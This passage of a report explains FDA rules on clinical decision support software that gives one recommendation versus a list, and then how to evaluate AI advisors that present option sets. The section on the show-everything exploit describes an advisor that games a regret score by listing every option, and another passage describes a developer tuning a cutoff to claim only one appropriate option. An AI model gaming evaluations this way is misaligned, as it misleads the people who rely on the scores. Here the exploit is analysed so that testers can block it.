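3. **Recommendations.** Its purpose is "supporting or providing recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis, or treatment".
4. **Independent review.** It lets the professional check the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

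Software that advises patients or their families doesn't qualify, however many options it lists, though other FDA policies may spare it from enforcement.

### From a required list to a tolerated single answer

The criteria don't specify how many recommendations the software must give. In its September 2022 guidance, FDA took the position that one specific answer was not enough. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces that guidance in *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite the year in the title. A list of treatments, ranked or unranked, met the recommendations criterion, but a specific treatment or a treatment plan for a particular patient did not. FDA also counted a risk score for a disease as a specific output.

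The agency was worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. It thought this might be more likely with a single answer than with a list, because the user may accept the answer without considering other information. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the transcript of a webinar that October, the list could contain a couple of options or a great many. An official said that advice to do nothing, if it appeared alone, sounded like a single output.

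The law firm Frier Levitt reports a common criticism that the rule forced developers to build "artificial choice" into tools even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best path. If a patient is allergic to every suitable drug but one, listing a second drug adds nothing useful and could mislead the clinician. Covington, another law firm, thought that FDA had relied heavily on the plural "recommendations", and that many people believed this went beyond what Congress intended. The plural is weak evidence for requiring several options, since software that gives one recommendation to each of a thousand patients also provides recommendations.

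The FDA relaxed its policy in guidance issued on January 6, 2026. The agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other three criteria. It reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

This is a promise about enforcement, and FDA's reading of the law has not changed. At an online town hall in March, officials repeated that software with a specific output still fails the recommendations criterion (transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, wrongly describes such software as potentially "non-device". For developers the result is the same for now, as *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out, but FDA can withdraw its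 discretion if it sees a need. A company that shows a single answer therefore takes a legal risk that a company showing a list avoids. Because the guidance is not binding, the company could argue in court that the Act itself allows one recommendation, but few companies would want to base a product on that argument.

### Examples on each side of the line

The FDA gives seven examples of single outputs that it does not intend to regulate, each with one or two variants that it does intend to regulate. The table shows five of the seven examples.

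| Single output that FDA tolerates | Variant that FDA regulates | Problem with the variant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of future heart trouble, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk in the next 24 hours | Too little time for review |
| One antibiotic, from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The tool also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Analyzes a signal |
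| A treatment plan for cognitive impairment | The tool also analyzes PET scans | Analyzes an image |
| One course of care for chronic low back pain | Acute back pain after an injury | Too little time for review |
| One diagnosis, when the alternatives are highly improbable | A definitive diagnosis from images or waveforms | Analyzes an image or signal, and directs the physician's judgment |

None of these examples shows a tool that recommends one good treatment while leaving out another, which is the case that a developer of an option-ranking tool most needs to understand. In all ten variants, the problem comes from the data, the time available or, in one case, an answer that is too definitive.

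The agency also changed an example about chemotherapy. In the 2022 guidance, a tool that identified a specific drug from the patient's diagnosis and biopsy was a device. The 2026 guidance replaces that example with a tool that identifies the patient as part of the group a drug is approved to treat, according to its label. FDA does not consider this tool a device if the physician can review the basis for its output. So a tool can apparently name one drug without being a device if it reports a fact about the label, although a busy physician might well read that as a recommendation.

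### Time pressure and the chance to check

In 2026, FDA moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review criterion. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, where a physician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where the physician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency believes urgency makes the bias worse because the user has no time to consider other information.

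A tool for a time-critical decision fails the independent-review criterion even if it gives a long list of options. FDA's examples of such tools include an alarm for stroke or sepsis and a program that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a larger hospital. A tool that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids can go unregulated.

The agency has not set a cutoff in hours. At the town hall, an official said the 24-hour heart prediction fails because the physician would not have time to consider its basis. The official added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours might pass, so a developer can't rely on the number of hours alone.

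Even without time pressure, a list is not enough if the physician can't check it. FDA describes two tools that rank approved treatments using a database of clinical studies:

- The one for cancer drugs is not a device. It gives the physician the full studies, a summary of how strong each one is, the studies that best match the patient, and the warnings on the drugs' labels.
- The one for depression is a device, because it leaves out the full studies and does not identify the best matches.

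The two lists could look identical on screen. For the water utility's board, the payoff table and the 22% switching point serve the same purpose as the studies. The FDA also recommends flagging missing data and putting the most relevant information first, to avoid overloading the reader.

Officials said at the town hall that software based on a language model may also meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables the physician to review the basis for its recommendations. A fluent explanation may not be enough, because the model can produce one for a bad recommendation as easily as for a good one. Links to the guideline and to the patient's results would help the physician check the recommendation.

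### What "clinically appropriate" means

FDA has not defined the term its new policy depends on. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. Covington lists this as an open question, and the town hall two months later did not settle it.

The example about diagnosis comes closest to a definition, because it allows a single answer when the alternatives are "highly improbable". There is no equivalent for treatments, where several may work, as when physicians can choose among several antibiotics, which is often the case. An official said that the antibiotic tool is covered "assuming" it has one clinically appropriate output, but the developer needs to know whether it does.

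For risk scores, the same official said that the policy applies where providing a single score is clinically appropriate. This seems to be a different test from the one for treatments, because it concerns whether one number is a suitable form of answer rather than whether there is a second acceptable option.

A strict reading would allow software to output a single treatment only if no other is medically defensible for the patient. A loose reading would allow it whenever one treatment is better than the rest. Under the loose reading, the rule would restrict very little, since almost any program that ranks treatments puts one first.

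### Two treatments, one on the screen

Suppose a tool helps eye doctors treat glaucoma, using only the diagnosis and other information in the medical record. For one patient, it finds that guidelines support both eye drops and a laser procedure. It estimates that drops control the disease in 78% of similar patients and the laser in 76%. (The figures are invented.) The tool displays only the drops as an option. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor can read the studies behind the recommendation.

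The tool meets the criteria on inputs and medical information. It fails the recommendations criterion because it gives one specific treatment. On the strict reading, FDA's promise not to enforce the rules doesn't cover the tool, because it has found two defensible treatments. The company could argue for the loose reading, but a lead of two percentage points is weak evidence that the drops are the only appropriate choice. The tool might also fail the independent-review criterion, since a doctor who never sees the runner-up can't check how close the comparison was.

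The result depends on what the doctor sees and why:

| Display | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drops and laser, in ranked order | Not a device | Not a device |
| Drops only, because the laser would be unsafe for this patient | Device | Device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Drops only, although the laser is also defensible | Device | Device, probably subject to enforcement |
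| Drops, with the laser behind a "more options" button | Unclear | Unclear |

The company should show both treatments. FDA's examples of software that can fall outside its regulation include a ranked list of glaucoma treatments. The company can still make the first choice prominent, as the sample reply to the water board does. Putting the second treatment behind a button is riskier, because a doctor who doesn't press it sees a single answer.

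The missing definition could also let developers game the rules. A developer could program the tool to discard any treatment with an estimated success rate below 77%. The tool would then exclude the laser, and the developer could claim that it had found only one appropriate option, although nothing about the patient or the evidence had changed. A sensible definition would depend on the medical evidence and not on the tool's settings.

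### Whether lists protect judgment

Little evidence supports the preference for lists. In 2022, FDA supported its claim about single answers with one source, a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings on automation bias in time-critical systems. Cooley objects that the paper is older than the widespread use of smartphones. The paper's subject matters more than its age. Urgent tools fail the independent-review criterion anyway, so the choice between a list and a single answer has legal effect mainly when the physician has time to think.

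The 2026 guidance no longer contains the claim that lists reduce automation bias, and cites the same paper only on the effect of time pressure. But FDA still treats a list differently from a single answer, and now cites no evidence that the difference protects patients. Among experiments with physicians, the sepsis study came closest to testing this. Its lists gave no clear protection against poor advice, but it covered only complex cases of an urgent illness. The assumption that lists protect patients remains largely untested for slower decisions, where it matters most.

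A ranked list also might not help much, because a doctor who is inclined to defer to the software can take the first item and ignore the others. The concern about deference is still reasonable, and Gonzalez and Newberger worry that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. A list doesn't solve that problem, because the whole list can be wrong.

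A better argument for showing both glaucoma treatments is that the tool has no information about what the patient wants. Someone who keeps forgetting daily drops may prefer the laser despite its slightly lower success rate. If the tool leaves out the laser and neither the doctor nor the patient thinks of it, they can't discuss it. This argument doesn't depend on automation bias, and it doesn't require the tool to show a second option when none is acceptable.

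FDA may come to put less weight on the number of options. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), FDA would consider how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be under the proposed framework. By those measures, a single suggestion that a doctor has time to review could be less risky than a list that a program acts on by itself. But the framework would not change the Cures Act, so developers would still have to start with the four criteria.

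## Testing an advisor that gives option sets

A company can compare its software with the FDA's criteria by looking at the screen, but it needs a test to find out whether the options shown are good. The usual test, which compares each answer with an answer key, does not work for option sets.

### Why an answer key fails

*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that pick from a pool of candidates, takes the standard approach of defining one "gold" option per case, the one with the highest utility, which a good agent should return. For the water utility, the gold option could be the strategy with the highest expected value. But a small shift in the odds changes that strategy from the small plant to the staged plan, so two testers who assume slightly different odds could mark the same answer differently. The gold option could instead be the best strategy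 for the demand that actually occurs, but then building in stages would always be marked wrong. Neither definition gives a sensible way to mark a list that contains the gold option and two others.

Hullman and colleagues explain why outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of decisions in general. Suppose a doctor examines a photo of a skin condition with features that usually indicate melanoma but sometimes psoriasis. If this patient has psoriasis, the doctor was still right to treat melanoma as the more likely diagnosis. Counting correct diagnoses also gives every error the same weight, although missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

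A single realized future is especially weak evidence about a robust plan, because such a plan gives up some payoff in most futures to avoid a bad result in a few. If low demand has a 30% chance and high demand 35%, building in stages earns 9.75 million more than the small plant on average. But the small plant earns more at low and middle demand, so a comparison based on one future would favor it 65% of the time. A tester would need results from nearly 60 similar, independent utilities before the staged plan's average lead reached twice its standard error, and each result would take decades. Simulated futures are the practical alternative, because they give a payoff for every strategy, including those nobody chose.

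### Setting up the test

1. **Fix the decision problems.** Before running the advisor, the tester writes down the strategies, the payoff model, and when the decision maker has to choose. The list of strategies must stay fixed because adding one can change the regret of all the others. Some problems should have one clearly best answer, to catch an advisor that always gives a list. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used this kind of control to test language models as judges. They included 2,566 comparisons in which one response was better on some criteria and worse on none, alongside 1,345 in which the criteria conflicted.
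2. **Hold back scenarios.** It is better to hide whole kinds of scenario than a random sample. If the tester hid 200 of the 1,200 Colorado River futures at random, the advisor would still see others very much like them. For the water utility, the tester could show the advisor the three levels of demand and hold back the delays in getting land. Long delays can turn the staged plan's payoff at high demand into a loss.
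3. **Include futures where the advisor's model is wrong.** For example, the advisor may assume that higher prices reduce demand, and in some test futures they don't. *YUKTI* has a test of this type, but its robust method had a hint about the error. Somebody other than the developer should therefore choose the errors, and should choose several.
4. **Compare the advisor with simpler alternatives.** An expected-value advisor shows whether a set is worth more than one answer. A fixed robust rule, such as minimax regret applied to the same table, shows whether the language model adds anything to a spreadsheet. People who get no advice show whether the advisor helps at all.

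The test would also benefit from an "advisor" that ignores the question and always recommends building in stages. Forecasting researchers use a similar baseline, which can be hard to beat. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from a prediction market and scored their probabilities by average squared error, where lower is better. On later events, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, while always giving the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability scored about 0.216.

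### What to measure

**Regret of the set.** As before, this is the best payoff on the full list minus the best payoff among the options shown, but the tester calculates it for each held-out scenario. The tester can report the average over the scenarios, the largest value, or both. The average depends on how the scenarios are weighted, so the tester should publish the weights.

**Regret of the choice** is the ordinary regret of the strategy a person picks after reading the list. The difference between it and the set regret is the loss from choosing badly within the list. If the set regret is low and the choice regret is high, the advisor found good options but presented them in a way that didn't help the person choose.

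If the advisor also reports probabilities, the tester can look for the cause of its mistakes. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates regret caused by wrong beliefs from regret caused by choosing badly given those beliefs. Suppose low demand has a 30% chance and high demand really has a 40% chance, so that building in stages is worth 68.5 million and the small plant 55 million. An advisor that reports a 10% chance of high demand and recommends the small plant loses 13.5 million because of a bad forecast. An advisor that reports 40% and still recommends the small plant loses the same amount because it chose badly, so a better forecast wouldn't help.

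**Coverage of distinct, defensible strategies.** The tester needs a reference list, for instance the strategies that are best under at least one credible set of odds. Recall is the share of the reference list that the advisor shows, and precision is the share of the advisor's list that belongs there. If the reference list is the small plant and the staged plan, the scores are:

| The advisor's list | Recall | Precision |
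| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 50% | 100% |
| Small, stages | 100% | 100% |
| Three versions of small, stages | 100% | 50% |
| All four strategies | 100% | 50% |

The third row counts only the first version of the small plant as correct. The reference list is the weak point, because an advisor would lose marks for a good idea the tester missed. Someone should review unexpected strategies before marking them wrong. The tester should also try both an ordinary question and a request for alternatives. Kirsten and colleagues found that ordinary questions could bring out as little as 1% of the variety that persistent probing did.

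**Accuracy of the failure conditions.** A warning can be graded on density and coverage, the measures used in scenario discovery. In the example with land delays, the warning "this plan may struggle if conditions change" applies to all 25 futures, so it catches every failure (100% coverage), but only 36% of the futures it flags are failures (36% density). That is the same as the overall failure rate, so the warning does not help separate failures from successes. The specific rule about demand and late land scored 89% on both measures, but it was derived from those same 25 futures, so a proper test would use new ones.

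**Stability.** The advisor should give much the same list when the tester rewords the question or adds an irrelevant option. Testers can reuse the rewording design from *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, which states the same odds as a chance of success or of failure, at four levels from 20% to 80%. Of the changes in advice it found, 98% were to or from "uncertain", so a test that counts only reversals between yes and no would miss nearly all of them. Putting the probabilities in a standard form beforehand cut the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

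Some changes are just randomness, so the tester must also repeat identical questions. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, show how to subtract this noise. They tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list, mostly on sorting customers' questions by topic. They fixed the test items and the analysis before measuring, and ran every list twice. Their estimate for each added option was

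squared shift = *d*² − (*n*₁² + *n*₂²) / 2.

Here *d* is the change in the log-odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, *n*₁ is the difference between repeats without the added option, and *n*₂ is the difference between repeats with it. This was averaged over many items. Every kind of added option had an effect, even an unrelated one that received at most 0.1% of the probability. Typical shifts were 0.20 to 0.52, and a shift of 0.5 moves a probability of 50% to about 62%.

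When Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the effect disappeared, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. Stability is therefore not worth maximizing by itself. An advisor that always recommends building in stages would be perfectly stable, even when that recommendation was wrong. The added option should also not be the best in any scenario, because other additions can legitimately change the answer under minimax regret.

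### The show-everything exploit

Adding an option never increases the regret of a set, so an advisor can get a perfect score by listing everything. Hullman and colleagues note the same loophole for conformal prediction sets, where listing every possible answer guarantees that the right one is included. For the water utility, a list of all four strategies has a regret of zero at every level of demand. But if demand is high and the board picks at random, its average regret is

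(0 + 90 + 30 + 160) / 4 = 70 million,

compared with 30 million if the advisor had simply recommended building in stages. The table shows the regrets at each level of demand, in millions of dollars:

| What the board does | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gets all four, always picks the best | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets all four, picks at random | 35 | 23.75 | 70 |
| Gets only the staged plan and builds it | 40 | 15 | 30 |

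The random choice does slightly better than the staged plan at low demand because the list includes waiting. But at the original odds of 30%, 50% and 20%, its average regret is 36.4 million, compared with 25.5 million for the staged plan.

One way to block the exploit is to charge the advisor a cost *k* for each option:

score(*S*) = average set regret + *k* × (number of options in *S*).

Lower scores are better. At the original odds, the best list of one is the small plant, with an average regret of 24 million. The best list of two is the small and large plants, with an average regret of 6 million. Adding the option to wait reduces the regret to zero. The list of three therefore scores best if *k* is below 6 million, the list of two scores best between 6 and 18 million, and the small plant alone scores best above 18 million. The full list never scores best, however small *k* is.

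But the tester has to invent *k*, and the answer depends on it. Length is also a rough measure of how confusing a list is. If demand is high and the board picks at random, average regret is higher for the list of three (83 million) than for the list of all four (70 million), because the longer list includes the staged plan.

The other way is to measure what people choose. A simulated reader can't fully replace them, because real people fall somewhere between always picking the best option and picking at random. A longer list is never worse for a reader who always picks the best option. If the reader picks at random, the average regret is the average of the options' own regrets, so a list can never beat its best option offered alone. At the original odds, a board that receives the small and large plants has to pick the right one about 65% of the time, at every level of demand, to do better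 than an expected-value advisor that recommends the small plant.

A tester can't rely on a figure from earlier experiments with people because their results vary too much, from no clear benefit for physicians to a large one in a firefighting game. But simulation can reduce the number of people needed. The tester can first calculate how accurate readers would have to be on each problem for the list to help, then recruit people only for problems where it's unclear whether they would be that accurate, skipping any list that needs readers to be right 99% of the time.

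### Who writes the test scenarios

An advisor that writes its own test will leave out the futures it didn't think of, which matter most. The developer may also build a test world in which the method does well, and the head of construction would probably supply many futures with high demand.

Since nobody is neutral, it is better to collect scenarios from several people and report the results for each source separately. Opponents of each plan can write scenarios in which it would fail badly, and the plant's operator can contribute local events, such as the flood of 1987. None of them should see the advisor's answers first. Averaging all the results together would give the most influence to whoever wrote the most scenarios, and it would hide the useful case in which a plan does well in the developer's scenarios but badly in the operator's.

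Past events make realistic tests, but a language model's training data may include how they ended. The tester can use events from after the model's training, or change names and figures so the model is less likely to recognize the case.

### Using one model to test another

The easiest way to get test scenarios is to have another language model write them. This works well only if the second model has different blind spots from the advisor, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that leading models have many of the same ones.

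Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. A standard formula converts such a correlation *r* into the number of independent sources that *n* models are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

For three models and a correlation of 0.77 this gives 1.2, though Spiro puts it at about 1.3. These models are old, and part of the correlation is unavoidable. Two perfect forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make identical errors on every toss. Li and colleagues measured the correlation of squared errors instead, which rose from 0.42 on events through 2024 to 0.62 on events from mid-2025 onward, though some of the later events still came before the newest model's training cutoff. If models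 share more of their errors on events they haven't read about, they will be less useful for testing long-range plans.

Tasks with known answers avoid the coin-toss problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges on a language task. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy.

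A simple calculation shows what this could mean for the water utility. Suppose the advisor and the testing model each overlook 20% of the important scenarios. If their blind spots were unrelated, the tester would catch 80% of what the advisor missed. With a correlation of 0.56, the chance that both overlook a scenario is

0.2² + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13%,

so the tester catches only 35% of the advisor's misses. The correlation for writing scenarios may differ from the one for judging responses, so these are only rough figures.

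Choosing a tester from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies as within one. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was much lower, at 0.07. On the same assumptions, a weaker tester that overlooks 40% of scenarios but has this lower correlation with the advisor would catch 53% of the advisor's misses, more than the stronger tester does.

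Testers should therefore measure how similar the models are. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 113 forecasting questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a specially trained open model differed more. Grok 4 ranked only third by itself, but removing it weakened the best team of five forecasts the most. For the utility, a few engineers could write 50 scenarios without using AI, and the tester could count how many both models leave out.

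Language models can also make mistakes when they grade the advice. Suppose a model has to choose the better of two option sets, one with less regret and the other shorter. If the instructions don't specify how much each criterion counts, neither set wins. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 200 simple comparisons with such conflicts, each in two orders. It picked a winner in 44% of the 400 trials, and in 30% of the trials it did so without stating how it had weighed the criteria. When given an explicit rule to withhold judgment if criteria conflict, it never picked a winner.

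That rule didn't solve the problem on real chatbot responses. Even when four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, the model named a winner in 16 of 45 trials, because its own ratings showed no conflict. For option sets, software should calculate regrets and apply the agreed weights. If a model rates something less exact, such as how clear a warning is, people should check a sample of its ratings.

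### Existing benchmarks

*Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (Steiner and Hochweber, 2026) comes closest to scoring option sets directly. The benchmark gives a model a list of math tasks and the ones a student has mastered, and the model must name every task the student is ready for and no others. Six recent models returned exactly the right set 61% of the time from task descriptions alone, and 96% of the time when they were also told which tasks depend on which. Ordinary software can compute the set perfectly from those dependencies, so that version of the test mostly measures how well a model reproduces a calculation. When the researchers changed the order of the tasks, the models gave the same set in 85% of cases. The researchers didn't repeat identical prompts, so some of the differences may be random.

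Two other benchmarks have useful ideas for testing single choices. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tests models on decisions with conflicting goals, such as assigning work efficiently or equally. It scores which goal a model leans toward, how consistent the model is, and whether it can do the task when given only one goal. The last score helps to distinguish a preference from a lack of skill. *DecisionPivot* (2026) groups questions that differ in one decisive detail and gives credit only if the model answers the whole group correctly. A tester could do the same with two versions of the utility's problem, one where the board must sign this month and one where it can wait.

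| Benchmark or study | What it scores | What it misses for option sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steiner and Hochweber | Whether a set matches a complete reference | Payoffs, and any benefit to the student |
| Kirsten and colleagues | How many valid answers a model gives | How good the answers are |
| *YUKTI* | Regret in held-out cases, some with a wrong model | What people choose |
| Fish and colleagues | How a model trades off conflicting goals | Sets |
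| *DecisionPivot* | Whether answers change when a decisive detail changes | Problems with several good answers |
| *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* | Stability when odds are reworded | Sets, and whether the advice is good |
| Pan and colleagues | Whether a judge names a winner that its instructions don't support | The advisor itself |

None of these evaluates an option set by both its payoffs in futures the advisor hasn't seen and the choices people make from it. The automated part of such a test needn't be expensive, since Steiner and Hochweber paid about $35 for their 2,400 responses. Getting enough water managers to read option sets and make decisions would cost far more.
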